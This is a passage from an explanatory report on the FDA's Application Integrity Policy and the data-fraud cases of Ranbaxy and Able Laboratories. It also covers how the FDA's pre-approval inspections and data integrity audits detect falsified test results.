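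The companies objected even more to letting false data in one application hold up unrelated ones, especially those for new brand-name drugs. The FDA replied that every company that had paid off FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent applications, and that in most cases where it found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it found more in others. It had also recently discovered untrue statements in applications for innovative animal drugs, so it saw no reason to treat the problem as limited to generics. Because these companies were already under suspicion, the pattern is weak evidence about the industry in general, but it was good evidence about suspected companies, the only ones to which the policy applies.

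Trade groups asked the FDA to exempt companies deceived by their own contractors. The agency promised only to consider whether the company knew or should have known that the data were false, and whether the same contractor had supplied data for other applications.

A company that wants to replace fraudulent data ordinarily has to file a whole new application, even if the false data came from a minor study. Some commenters found this unduly harsh, but the requirement is meant to keep companies from gaining an advantage through fraud. For example, a company might invent six-month stability results in order to file early. If the FDA caught it a year later, the real results would exist by then, and a company allowed to substitute them would keep its earlier place in the review queue without penalty.

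The new application must identify what was false in the old one, and the chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the new one is true. Companies protested that no executive can know every figure. The FDA agreed, and explained that the signature means the executive has made sure that proper controls exist and that people follow them. This makes it harder for the executive to blame a rogue laboratory manager if data are falsified again.

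One commenter on outside audits reminded the FDA of a consultant who had missed false statements in generic applications, as American Therapeutics' consultant had. The agency said it would not accept a consultant's findings without further investigation of its own. It wanted the audits mainly because its staff was too small to search every file, and a good audit would show inspectors where to look. Gibbs later proposed lifting the policy as soon as the auditor was satisfied, since waiting for the FDA's inspection can add months. That delay seems justified, given what the consultants missed in 1989 and 1990.

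### Objections to the policy

In 1991 the FDA had no power to debar anyone, and commenters accused it of doing so anyway, without a hearing. The agency replied that deferring a review is neither a sanction nor a final decision. It could still approve the application, and if it refused, the company would get whatever procedure the law provides. Gibbs disagreed. He wrote that the law allows the FDA to withdraw an approval based on false information, but does not imply that it can stop reviewing one application because another is suspect. He also thought that a year without reviews could hurt a company more than many of the statutory penalties.

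The FDA's distinction is real, but it would do little to help a generic company hoping to reach the market first. In its 1990 proposal, the agency said it expected to return a cleared generic application to its old place in the queue, less the time the assessment took, but the final policy left the matter to each centre. The policy also has no time limit, and Hill Dermaceuticals spent ten years on the AIP list. By contrast, the 1992 Act caps refusals linked to a criminal investigation at three years.

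Gibbs suggested that the FDA at least tell a company of its plans and hear its side first, since a week's delay would not hurt the public. This seems right. A warned company might tamper with the evidence, as Bolar did with its capsules, but inspectors have usually been through the company's records by the time a centre is ready to invoke the policy.

Other commenters wanted a binding regulation with objective criteria for when the FDA could act. The agency said that the policy was a directive to its own managers and bound nobody. The FDA therefore cannot order a company to hire a consultant, and it said that it would use its usual legal remedies if a company refused to make corrections. But a company that wants its applications reviewed has little choice, and it cannot hold the agency to a schedule. When one commenter asked for a timetable for reinspections, the FDA called the idea impractical.

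The agency's weakest reply concerns voluntary disclosure. One commenter described a company that discovers fraud in its own files and thinks the FDA is unlikely to find it. The company has little reason to confess, because it would face the same deferral and the same new application as a company that got caught. The Department of Defense already gave its contractors some credit for coming forward. The FDA agreed that incentives were important but said that they belonged in its policy on civil and criminal penalties. It also declined to make a general exception for companies that cooperated once an investigation had begun. Its position has some logic, because confessing to false data does not make them reliable, but the FDA could have kept the requirement for a new application and still offered, for example, a faster assessment. Gibbs thought in 2005 that a company that reported and corrected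 its own wrongdoing might escape the list, but the written policy does not promise this.

Commenters also disagreed about how the FDA should handle important drugs. Some warned against punishing a company by delaying a medicine that had no substitute. Another complained that words like "ordinarily" and "generally" let the agency avoid acting. The FDA kept the words, and said that promising treatments, such as drugs for AIDS, could continue to get priority review while it checked their data. The 1998 procedures allow exceptions for breakthroughs, for medically necessary products, and for cases where other suppliers cannot meet demand. The centre can grant an exception even if the company hasn't asked for one. These exceptions are humane, but they weaken the threat against a company whose product patients cannot do without.

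### A list that hardly changes

As of August 2026, the list named eleven firms. Four made drugs, one made biological products and six made devices. The FDA marks five of them as out of business. The revision history goes back to April 2003 and records only five additions, most recently Hill Dermaceuticals in October 2011, after a consent decree. Ranbaxy, added in 2009, is the only one of the eleven firms among those additions, so the other ten have probably been on the list for more than two decades.

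The agency has not abolished the policy. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy Contact List*, updated in March 2023, still names the staff responsible for it in each centre. FDA does not say on its page of listed companies why it has added no new names, but there are several likely reasons. Under the policy's procedures, cases with a single bad application tend to go back to ordinary review. FDA can also stop review of particular applications without a public listing, through what Gibbs calls integrity holds. He reported in 2005 that the device centre was said to use them frequently. Listing a company also risks a court challenge to FDA's authority, which no company had brought by 2005.

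The biggest reason is probably that the FDA has stronger tools. Deferral only blocks future approvals, whereas an import alert can keep a foreign factory's products out of the country. In 2013 the FDA sent warning letters over data integrity to a series of Indian manufacturers, many of which then came under import alerts, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. BioPharm International's *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance* (2016) reported that the FDA was citing warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees as the consequences of such violations.

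These tools can have much the same effect as a listing. The Canadian company Apotex withdrew 31 generic applications after data integrity failures at two plants in Bangalore, according to the Pink Sheet's *Don't Panic* (2019). Apotex does not appear in the list's revision history.

The policy's corrective actions have also stayed in use longer than its list. In its 2018 guidance on factory records, the FDA recommends that companies with data integrity problems find out how far the problems go, assess the effect on their applications and adopt a corrective plan. It says these expectations "mirror those developed for the Application Integrity Policy". They are somewhat softer, though. The 2016 draft told companies to hire an outside auditor and remove those responsible, while the final version says only that a remedy "may include" these steps.

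When a contract laboratory's data are unreliable, the FDA now writes to the laboratory and rejects its studies, whichever companies paid for them. This suits the problem better than the 1991 policy, which applies to applicants and would require the FDA to deal with each of the laboratory's customers separately. In February 2024, the FDA also warned device makers that a growing number of test results from outside laboratories were fabricated or copied from other companies' submissions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

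The FDA now does much of the old policy's work during ordinary review. In April 2025 Darby Kozak, deputy director of the FDA's generic drugs office, said that data integrity issues were the main reason generic approvals missed their target dates (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA official says data integrity issues are the main reason for ANDA delays*). A doubtful application is still delayed, but the public does not see the company's name on a list.

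Import alerts, like the AIP, are weaker when patients need the drug, because the FDA can grant exemptions. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Rx Roulette*, ProPublica found that factories under import bans had together shipped more than 150 drugs or key ingredients to the United States under exemptions. At one of these factories, workers had manipulated tests to hide glass and other contaminants in injectable drugs. ProPublica also found that the FDA did not regularly test the exempted drugs.

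## The Ranbaxy case

Ranbaxy Laboratories, which the FDA added to its AIP list in 2009, was India's largest drugmaker and the first foreign generics company to sell in the United States. In August 2005, one of its former managers told the FDA that the company was falsifying data. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013. For most of the time between those dates, the company kept selling drugs to Americans and winning new approvals. Most of what is known about events inside the company comes from Eban, who drew on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with over a dozen current and former employees. Court papers and FDA letters confirm part of her account, but Ranbaxy never admitted the rest.

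### The review of 2004

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of prequalified medicines, whose supporting data it has reviewed. In 2004 its inspectors visited Vimta Laboratories, an Indian CRO that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. According to Eban, they found identical results for different patients, as if someone had photocopied them. WHO was more guarded in public. The HIV news service aidsmap reported that WHO described "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and those it had received, but said it had no evidence that the drugs were substandard.

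The two descriptions point to different culprits, since identical results suggest that the laboratory invented data, while a mismatch could mean that somebody altered the data after they left the laboratory. Vimta's technical director told Eban that the company's studies were "carried out as required", that it had not meant them for use outside India, and that it did not know what Ranbaxy had sent to WHO.

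On 18 August 2004, Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, showed WHO's letter to Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who had spent ten years at Bristol-Myers Squibb. Another executive had told Kumar that the problem went well beyond Vimta. Kumar asked Thakur to check the company's data for every drug in every market.

Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and told them to compare the raw manufacturing data with what Ranbaxy had told regulators there. Nobody at the company had done this before, according to ThePrint's *How Ranbaxy faked manufacturing data for all drugs*, an extract from Eban's later book. As Thakur remembered it, an assistant in the regulatory department guessed that 50 to 60% of the American files contained data that did not match the company's own. The assistant's guess was about the same for Europe and 100% for India, where he said no regulator ever looked.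 The review found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. A regulatory official who talked to Thakur at the start disputes his account and says that management ordered the review because it did not know about the misconduct.

Late that year Kumar showed 24 slides to five members of the board's scientific committee, including the chief executive, Brian Tempest, and the board's chairman. According to the slides, more than 200 products in over 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". Kumar proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling the regulators. He said he would resign unless he got full authority to do this, and he resigned within two days.

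On 9 November WHO announced that Ranbaxy had voluntarily withdrawn its remaining HIV drugs from the list (Clayden, *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list*). The company promised to retest them, and some AIDS campaigners praised it for dealing with a bad contractor. According to Eban, Ranbaxy's executives had decided not to disclose anything further. WHO restored seven of the drugs in 2005, after other laboratories had run new bioequivalence tests (company announcement, reported in aidsmap, *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*).

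Thakur stayed until April 2005. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company then accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says the company's IT staff planted the evidence.

### Thakur's letters and the 2006 inspection

In one of the emails Eban obtained, written in January 2005 as Ranbaxy prepared to send its HIV data back to WHO, a project manager said that "the last thing we want is to have another inspection at Dewas", one of the company's Indian plants. The head of stability testing at Dewas reported that 22 important products needed routine updates and that data was "not available for any of the products". Ranbaxy moved production for the American market to a newer plant at Paonta Sahib. Eban believes the company hoped to submit honest data from there and leave the old false data behind.

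On 15 August 2005, Thakur wrote under a false name to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to WHO, posing as a company scientist whose bosses made him falsify data. When nobody answered, he wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and Edwin Rivera-Martinez, an official in the drug centre, asked him to join a conference call. Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV medicine for children. Rivera-Martinez told him that the agency had made the decision before it received his information and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

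The FDA believed Thakur. In October, Rivera-Martinez's division asked for urgent inspections and advised the inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because Thakur had said that Ranbaxy fabricated documents overnight. The agency then gave the company almost three months' notice, which was standard for a foreign inspection. In January, Thakur passed on word from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at both plants, producing records for the inspectors.

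An FDA team had found nothing wrong at Paonta Sahib in December 2004, but the inspectors who arrived on 20 February 2006 knew where to look. They found that written procedures allowed staff to discard raw data, and that refrigerators held hundreds of stability samples with no log of what they were or how long they had been there. They also took samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of an acne drug, which broke down long before its expiry date. In June the FDA sent a warning letter. The agency said it would consider no new applications for drugs made at the plant until Ranbaxy corrected the problems, but the drugs already on sale stayed on the market.

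Ranbaxy told the FDA that it had "never thrown away or ignored" data and that the wording of its procedures had given the wrong impression. It blamed the Sotret result on the FDA's test method. In November 2006 Malvinder Singh, the founder's grandson and by then chief executive, led a delegation to the agency to get the hold lifted. The FDA asked to see the reports from Parexel's audits of Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy, which had hired the consulting firm, had already described or shown parts of 12 of these reports to support its case, according to Scrip (2008), but it claimed that the full reports were legally privileged.

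According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel audit reports come under scrutiny thanks to Ranbaxy’s FDA lawsuit* (2015), a judge later found that Ranbaxy lost its application for clarithromycin, an antibiotic, because it had withheld the audits. It could otherwise have sold the drug from early 2008. Because a criminal inquiry was under way, a lawyer might have advised Ranbaxy to keep the audits secret whatever they contained. But when a company quotes from an audit and withholds the rest, the regulator has good reason to want to see the rest.

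### From the search to the import ban

On 14 February 2007 armed investigators searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, and took the computers. David Nelson, an investigator for the House committee that oversees the FDA, says an agency official assured him that the search had nothing to do with drug quality. In April Thakur filed suit under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

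In July Ranbaxy's lawyer sent the FDA the results of the company's own check of its stability data, which the FDA quoted at length in its AIP letter of February 2009. On 22 February 2006, during the inspection, Ranbaxy had counted 239 samples for American applications in the refrigerators. Of these, 129 belonged to ongoing studies, and all 171 reports on them had wrong test dates. The company also found 122 reported values that did not match the raw data. A wider audit found 2,257 wrong dates and 1,385 wrong test results in pending applications, and 1,676 errors in 15 approved ones.

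The thousands of wrong dates followed a pattern that suggests more than disorganisation. The reports showed tests at three, six and nine months, as the protocol required, when the laboratory had sometimes done all of them within a few days. In one application, the original report gave a pass for an impurity that had exceeded its limit. The corrections were also unreliable. In July 2007 Ranbaxy told one FDA office that it had refrigerated some samples of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, for up to 116 days. In November it sent the generics office corrected reports for the same batches that did not mention refrigeration, and some of their dates and results were different.

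In June 2008 Singh and his brother agreed to sell their 34% of Ranbaxy to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo for $2 billion. About three weeks later the Justice Department asked a court to make Ranbaxy and Parexel produce the audits, and alleged "a pattern of systemic fraudulent conduct". Ranbaxy called the allegations "baseless", according to KFF Health News' *U.S. Investigating Indian Pharmaceutical Company Ranbaxy Over Generic Drugs*. The company pointed out that the FDA had tested over 200 random samples of its products and found that all met their specifications, Business Standard reported. Singh told journalists that a multinational and an Indian rival were trying to bring down the share price.

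The FDA inspected both plants again in early 2008. At Batamandi, a unit of Paonta Sahib, batch records carried the signatures or initials of employees who were absent that day. On 16 September the agency stopped imports of more than 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It made an exception for acyclovir capsules, an antiviral, because Ranbaxy was the only supplier to the US market.

### The AIP letter, the decree and the plea

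On 25 February 2009 the FDA invoked the AIP for every application with data from Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy responded that the agency had no evidence that the drugs on sale were substandard.

Dewas was not covered, although Thakur had named both plants. The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) makes worse allegations about Dewas than about the other plant. It alleges that Ranbaxy submitted stability results 19 times, across at least five applications, when it had no samples to test, and that it tested 89 batches between one and 18 months after the dates it gave. The FDA raised its doubts about the Dewas data with the company at a meeting in April 2011, more than five years after first inspecting the plant.

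The government filed the complaint in January 2012 together with a settlement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012), in which Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Ranbaxy had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. The head of that office could block any application and had to tell the FDA within five days of recommending that the company discipline someone or withdraw an application. Ranbaxy also had to pay an independent expert to audit its past applications. If it withdrew a tainted application within 90 days to escape the audit, it could never apply for that drug again or pass the application to another company. Ranbaxy gave up its 180-day exclusivity on three other generics, according to Florence, Luce and colleagues in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*,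 a note from the law firm Skadden. The FDA asks for much of this under the AIP, but a company that breaks a court order can be held in contempt, as the U.S. Department of Justice pointed out.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felonies. One count was for selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, two were for failing to report problems on time, and four were for false statements to the FDA. The subsidiary agreed to pay a $130 million fine and forfeit $20 million. Ranbaxy also agreed to pay $350 million to settle civil claims, with $231.8 million going to the federal government and the rest to the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million from the federal share. The two sides agreed that the company had gained $100 million from its crimes, and Florence and colleagues note that this put the fine at the low end of the sentencing range. Prosecutors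 charged no current or former executive.

### What Ranbaxy admitted

Under American law, a drug is adulterated if its maker breaks the manufacturing rules, even if nobody shows that the drug itself is defective. Ranbaxy USA admitted to selling adulterated batches of Sotret, gabapentin (an epilepsy drug) and ciprofloxacin (an antibiotic) in 2005 and 2006. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, it also admitted that one batch of Sotret failed a stability test in January 2003 and that it kept distributing the batch for another 13 months. Outside consultants had told the company about violations at the two plants in 2003 and 2005, before the FDA's findings in 2006.

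The false statements concerned the dates of stability tests on four antibiotics made at Dewas. The statements appeared in annual reports, which companies file on drugs that are already approved. The plea therefore did not establish that Ranbaxy had obtained any approval with invented data, which was Thakur's main allegation. The civil settlement did not establish this either, because it involved no finding of liability beyond the plea.

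| Method | Main evidence | Admitted in the plea? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false dates for stability tests | Ranbaxy's own audit; FDA inspections | Yes, for four antibiotics |
| Keeping stability samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods | FDA inspections | Yes |
| Reporting stability results without any samples | The government's 2012 complaint | No |
| Signing batch records for absent staff | FDA inspection in 2008 | No |
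| Inventing data or borrowing them from other products | Kumar's report and slides, quoted by Eban | No |
| Passing off small development batches as exhibit batches | Thakur's lawsuit; former employees | No |
| Testing the brand-name drug in place of the generic | Thakur's lawsuit; former employees | No |
| Forging and backdating procedures | Thakur's account | No |

The refrigerator matters because cold slows ageing. A sample due for its six-month test would leave the warm chamber on time and then sit at 4°C, sometimes for months, before anyone tested it. None of this appeared in the report. Ranbaxy could only estimate how long each sample had been refrigerated, so nobody could work out afterwards what the result meant.

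Borrowing data was more deliberate. According to Kumar's report, the company presented its best manufacturing results from one country to regulators in another as data on the drug it sold there. Eban also describes how the company skipped the exhibit batches that an American application requires. It tested much smaller development batches and described them as full-size. After approval, it went straight to commercial production of a drug that nobody had tested at that scale.

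Thakur's lawsuit also alleged that Ranbaxy ground up brand-name drugs, put the powder in capsules and tested them as its own, according to the law firm Mahany & Ertl. Vitarine and Bolar had done much the same in the 1980s. Kathy Spreen, a former executive in the American office, told Eban that she became suspicious when the blood-level curves for two Ranbaxy drugs exactly matched those for the brand-name versions. Even two batches from one factory differ slightly. Spreen asked repeatedly for the underlying data but never got it.

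Executives also carried brand-name drugs to India in their suitcases. A document the FDA received lists 17 people from the New Jersey office who took undeclared drugs through Indian customs in 2007 and 2008. Some former employees suspect that the drugs went into bioequivalence tests, but Eban could not confirm this, and companies have legitimate reasons to study a rival's pills. The story about forged procedures is second-hand, because Thakur's team only heard that officials had backdated a document and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old.

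In response to Eban's questions, Singh's spokesman "denied and rejected" any suggestion of misconduct. Tempest declined to comment. Arun Sawhney, the chief executive in 2013, said the company was disappointed by "the conduct of the past".

### Why it took eight years

The FDA told Eban that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time. This is a fair defence of its actions in the first year. Thakur had left the company and could not produce the raw data, and a failed case might have protected Ranbaxy permanently. The agent in charge of his case told him that proving even half of his claims would bring down the company, and that "to lose on a technicality would be a crime in itself".

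The defence gets weaker from August 2006, when Ranbaxy sent the FDA corrected reports showing that its applications for fluconazole and ciprofloxacin tablets contained false test dates. Ranbaxy repeated the false dates in later annual reports. By July 2007 the FDA had the company's own count of several thousand errors. The agency did not have to prove intent to invoke the AIP, but it waited another 19 months to do so.

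FDA officials defended the pace of enforcement at a press briefing in September 2008. In FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008), Deborah Autor, the head of drug compliance, says that the problems in 2006 did not justify an import ban, that the agency gave Ranbaxy a chance to correct them, and that the 2008 inspections showed it had not. She also says that the problems at Dewas in 2006 were not significant, but the government later cited incomplete test data and batch records from the 2006 Dewas inspection in court.

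Autor's other argument was that every sample the FDA had tested met its specifications. Eban disputes this, because the FDA's own tests had found that Sotret broke down early. Even if every sample had passed, the reassurance would have been limited, because testing a tablet's content shows only how much drug it contains that day. It does not show how the tablet will hold up over two years or how well the body absorbs it, and Ranbaxy was accused of inventing data on both. The FDA was right that it had no evidence of harm to patients, but reports of side effects would be a poor way to find such harm because, as a journalist suggested at the briefing, patients who take a weak pill may never know.

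Nelson thought that the FDA should have recalled every Ranbaxy drug and made the company refile every application. That would have gone beyond the evidence, since the FDA had found acceptable conditions at other Ranbaxy plants. A recall limited to drugs from Paonta Sahib and Dewas is harder to dismiss. The agency advised patients to keep taking the pills, but it also said that other manufacturers could replace everything except acyclovir, so it did not expect a shortage. Replacing all the stock in pharmacies at once might have been harder than stopping new shipments, though the officials did not make that argument.

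Ranbaxy caused much of the delay itself. In 2015, federal judge Beryl Howell wrote that the company had "stymied" the FDA "at nearly every turn" and had taken over a year to hand over audit reports, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015). The two sides also took 17 months to finish the consent decree after the FDA sent Ranbaxy a draft in August 2010.

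The FDA's offices also failed to act together. During the investigation, the agency tentatively approved five Ranbaxy generics from the plants under suspicion, according to Howell's *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Tentative approval means that an application meets the FDA's requirements but final approval has to wait, usually for a patent to expire. The FDA maintained that it had never given tentative approval to drugs from a plant that broke the manufacturing rules. Howell accepted that this was the policy and called the consistent failure to follow it "stunning".

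### Generic Lipitor and the first filer's place in the queue

A first filer normally loses its 180 days of exclusive sales if it does not get tentative approval within 30 months of applying. The FDA's mistaken tentative approvals therefore helped Ranbaxy keep its claim to exclusivity for drugs it could not deliver, while competitors had to wait. In November 2014 the agency revoked two of these approvals, for the heartburn drug esomeprazole and the antiviral valganciclovir. Ranbaxy sued to restore them and lost. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, the court excused the FDA's long delay in correcting its mistake partly because Ranbaxy's false reporting had caused the delay.

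In November 2011, more than two and a half years after the AIP letter, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor and let the company keep its exclusivity. An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency has to judge applications plant by plant, and that the data problems had occurred elsewhere. But Ranbaxy had first applied to make the drug at one of the Indian plants that the FDA later blacklisted, and the agency let it switch to a factory in the United States.

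The consent decree makes the plant-by-plant argument seem less plausible. Under the decree, an application counts as tainted if it ever contained data from Paonta Sahib or Dewas, even if the company has since replaced those data. The decree exempts one application by number, the one for generic Lipitor. The exemption suggests that the general rule might otherwise have covered that application, though it does not prove that any of the application's data were false.

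Approving the drug was defensible, because millions of Americans took Lipitor and a dispute over Ranbaxy's exclusivity could have kept other generics off the market, as happened with valganciclovir. But the FDA had had since 2006 to decide whether Ranbaxy still deserved to be first, and it could have moved faster. It also gave up its best bargaining position by approving the drug two months before the government announced the decree. In November 2012 Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained tiny glass particles. The FDA said the recall was unrelated to how it had approved the drug, and allowed sales to resume the following March.

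### After the plea

The decree allowed the FDA to extend it to more Ranbaxy plants. The FDA used this power to bar drugs from the company's factories at Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014, according to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Both bans came after the company had accepted court supervision and promised to reform.

Daiichi Sankyo paid $4.6 billion for control of Ranbaxy in 2008. In March 2010, the buyer's head of strategy told Fortune, "I never thought that we were fooled." But Daiichi Sankyo later took the Singh brothers to arbitration. In 2016, a tribunal in Singapore found that the brothers had concealed the seriousness of the American investigations from Daiichi Sankyo, and awarded it damages.

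The Indian company Sun Pharma agreed in 2014 to buy Ranbaxy for a reported $3.2 billion, according to Top Class Actions (2022), and completed the merger in March 2015. In 2017 Sun got permission to resume operations at Mohali, but in May 2023 it received another letter about non-compliance there.

Sun also inherited a lawsuit from buyers of generic drugs. The buyers claimed that they had overpaid because Ranbaxy's flawed applications held its place in the approval queue and delayed competitors' cheaper versions of valganciclovir and of valsartan, a blood pressure drug. Sun settled for $485 million and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fierce Pharma's *Sun Pharma forks over $485M to settle long-running legal battle* reported. The court gave final approval on 19 September 2022, according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Ranbaxy Generic Drug Application Antitrust Litigation*. The settlement was nearly as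 large as the $500 million that Ranbaxy agreed to pay in 2013.

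## Able Laboratories and factory inspections before approval

Ranbaxy's plants were in India, and the company had almost three months to prepare for the FDA's 2006 visit to Paonta Sahib. Able Laboratories made its generics in New Jersey, where inspectors needed no visa or translator. Its staff still falsified test results from about 1999 until May 2005, according to *United States of America v. Dilip Patel*, the Justice Department's charge against one of the company's laboratory managers.

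The FDA failed to expose the fraud at Able Laboratories in seven pre-approval inspections, which are visits to a factory named in a pending application. Spectroscopy (2023), a trade magazine for laboratory scientists, explains that the inspectors read only paper printouts, not the electronic records.

### How Able turned failures into passes

To measure how much drug a tablet contains, a chemist dissolves the tablet and runs the liquid through an instrument that separates the ingredients. The instrument produces a chromatogram, a curve with a peak for each substance. Software converts the area of the drug's peak into a percentage of the labelled dose, using the sample weight entered by the chemist and a processing method, the settings that determine where each peak begins and ends. A chemist who changes the weight or the settings can get a different result from the same sample.

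Four investigators spent parts of May and June 2005 at Able. They found failing results in the electronic files that appeared nowhere in the laboratory notebooks. These are a few examples from the Form FDA 483 that FDA (2005) gave the company:

| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol, a heart drug: amount dissolved from one tablet after 3 months' storage (minimum 85%) | 30.9% | 102.8% |
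| Nitroglycerin, for chest pain: drug content | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine, for diarrhoea: atropine content after 21 months (minimum 80%) | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, a painkiller: propoxyphene at one spot in the powder mix | 238.5% | 103.2% |

Some of the original failing results may have been wrong, since chemists sometimes spill samples or mix up vials. A laboratory may discard a failing result if it investigates and finds such an error. Able's chemists skipped the investigation and repeated the test or recalculated the result until it passed, so nobody can now tell which failures were real.

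In one batch of the painkiller, the drug content measured 89.9%. The chemist changed the sample weight entered in the calculation until the result passed, at 95.9%. If the true weight was 100 milligrams, entering 93.7 would have raised the result that much. Two tablets from another batch failed to dissolve properly, and someone cut and pasted the headings on the chromatograms so that the replacement tests seemed to belong to the original run. A reviewer with the paper file would have seen a single run in which every tablet passed.

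Able also used its false data to get the FDA's permission to stop testing whether the painkiller's powder was evenly mixed. Its March 2004 request included only passing results and left out failures in 12 batches, including the one with the 238.5% reading. The FDA agreed that September.

The company's quality unit was supposed to catch such things, but it did not review the electronic data or the software's audit trail, the log of who changed what and when. Shashikant Shah, the vice president for quality and head of the unit, knew of the practices and ordered some of them, according to the complaint filed by the stock market regulator, SEC (2007). The complaint also reports that Able's sales nearly doubled between 2002 and 2004, to over $103 million, and that the company credited the growth mainly to new FDA approvals.

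### The collapse and the guilty pleas

Able recalled several products in early 2005 over improper laboratory practices, then notified the FDA and began an internal review, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products*. The investigators who arrived on 2 May therefore had more reason for suspicion than their predecessors. On 19 May the company stopped all shipments, its chief executive resigned, and its share price fell 75%. It then recalled all 3,184 batches it had on the market and filed for bankruptcy in July. In August the FDA withdrew ten of Able's approvals at the company's request, according to the FDA's *Able Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Ten Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2005).

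Shah and three supervisory chemists pleaded guilty on 8 March 2007, according to the SEC's *Shashikant C. Shah*. Shah admitted conspiring to distribute adulterated and misbranded drugs and to commit securities fraud. He had made $909,000 by selling Able shares while the public knew nothing about the laboratory. By August 2007, six people from the quality control department had pleaded guilty. They described in their plea agreements a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company", according to the Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007).

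A court sentenced Shah to 18 months, and the FDA debarred Shah and three others, according to RAPS. The FDA did not issue the debarment notice for Ashish Macwan, one of the chemists, until nearly seven years after the company closed (FDA, 2012).

### The pre-approval inspection programme

After Able, the FDA rewrote Compliance Program 7346.832, its instructions for pre-approval inspections, so that inspectors would examine computer systems first and treat paper as secondary. It issued the new version in May 2010 but put it fully into effect only in May 2012, partly to give inspectors time for training, according to Spectroscopy's *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections*. The new version took full effect seven years after the Able inspection.

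The current version, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026 and sets four objectives.

The first is readiness for commercial manufacturing. On every visit, inspectors check whether the company has dealt with the problems it met while developing the drug, and whether its process can work at full scale. For example, they follow up on batches that failed for no known reason and on operators who have worked around the written instructions. When the risk calls for it, they also check ingredient testing, contamination controls, and complaint handling. A new building or a very potent drug would be a reason to check contamination controls.

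The second objective, conformance to the application, also applies to every visit. Inspectors compare the factory's equipment, methods and batch records with what the company told the FDA. They pay special attention to the biobatch, the batch that volunteers took in the bioequivalence study. To confirm that the company made it, they can check shipping records, equipment logs and stocks of raw material, much as inspectors did in 1989. They also confirm that the active ingredient came from the supplier named in the application. The instructions also cover the possibility that a "shadow factory" makes the drug without the FDA's knowledge.

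The third is the data integrity audit, and the fourth is commitment to quality in pharmaceutical development. For the fourth, inspectors judge whether senior managers support careful development work and understand the remaining risks, on a site's first pre-approval inspection and from time to time afterwards. It is the weakest of the four, because inspectors may list a shortcoming under it on Form 483 only if they can tie it to a breach of the manufacturing rules. The FDA mostly uses what it learns to plan later inspections.

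### The data integrity audit

Inspectors do not have time to check every number in an application. They may pick important data sets or choose at random, and the FDA recommends checking results on stability, dissolution, impurities and dose consistency between tablets. Before the visit, the lead inspector can ask the reviewers in the drug centre which figures look odd.

Their advice matters because random checks can easily miss a small fraud. If a company has falsified 5% of its many data sets and an inspector checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one false set is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company has falsified 20%, the chance is about 89%. A company that falsifies only the few results that would have blocked its approval is therefore the hardest to catch, unless someone knows which results to check.

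For each data set, the inspector compares the summary in the application with the chromatograms, notebooks and electronic files behind it. The FDA distinguishes between factual and contextual integrity. Data have factual integrity if the submitted figure follows directly from the original record. In a drug content test, for example, the peak area on the chromatogram must give the reported content. Data have contextual integrity if the surrounding records also support the figure. In the same test, the full sequence of runs must show every sample tested, with no unreported failures.

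Many of Able's reported results could have passed a check of factual integrity, because there was a genuine chromatogram of a passing sample. The surrounding records revealed the problem. An inspector who opens the electronic sequence can see that the laboratory tested tablets 1 and 5 twice, and can ask what happened the first time. Inspectors should also ask about gaps in a sequence, repeated tests of one sample without a good reason, batches missing from the stability programme, and test results identical to those of an earlier batch.

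When figures don't match, inspectors identify the people involved and find out whether the company left out data it should have reported. If they see a pattern, they should consider extending the inspection to drugs already on sale. If those drugs have the same problem, the FDA's inspection office should consider recommending that the agency apply its little-used Application Integrity Policy.

The audit works only if records of the failing runs still exist. They did at Able, because the chemists had falsified the paperwork but left the electronic originals in place. Laboratory staff who have read about Able may delete the originals, or run trial samples on an instrument that isn't connected to the main system. The inspector then has to rely on the audit trail, or on indirect evidence such as missing stock.

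### When the FDA visits and when it does not

The FDA does not inspect every factory before approval. Within 60 days of receiving an application, its drug centre normally decides whether to request an inspection. It considers the factory's record, how hard the drug is to make, and any doubts about the data. The FDA may skip the inspection if the factory has passed one for a similar or more complex product and there are no new concerns, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

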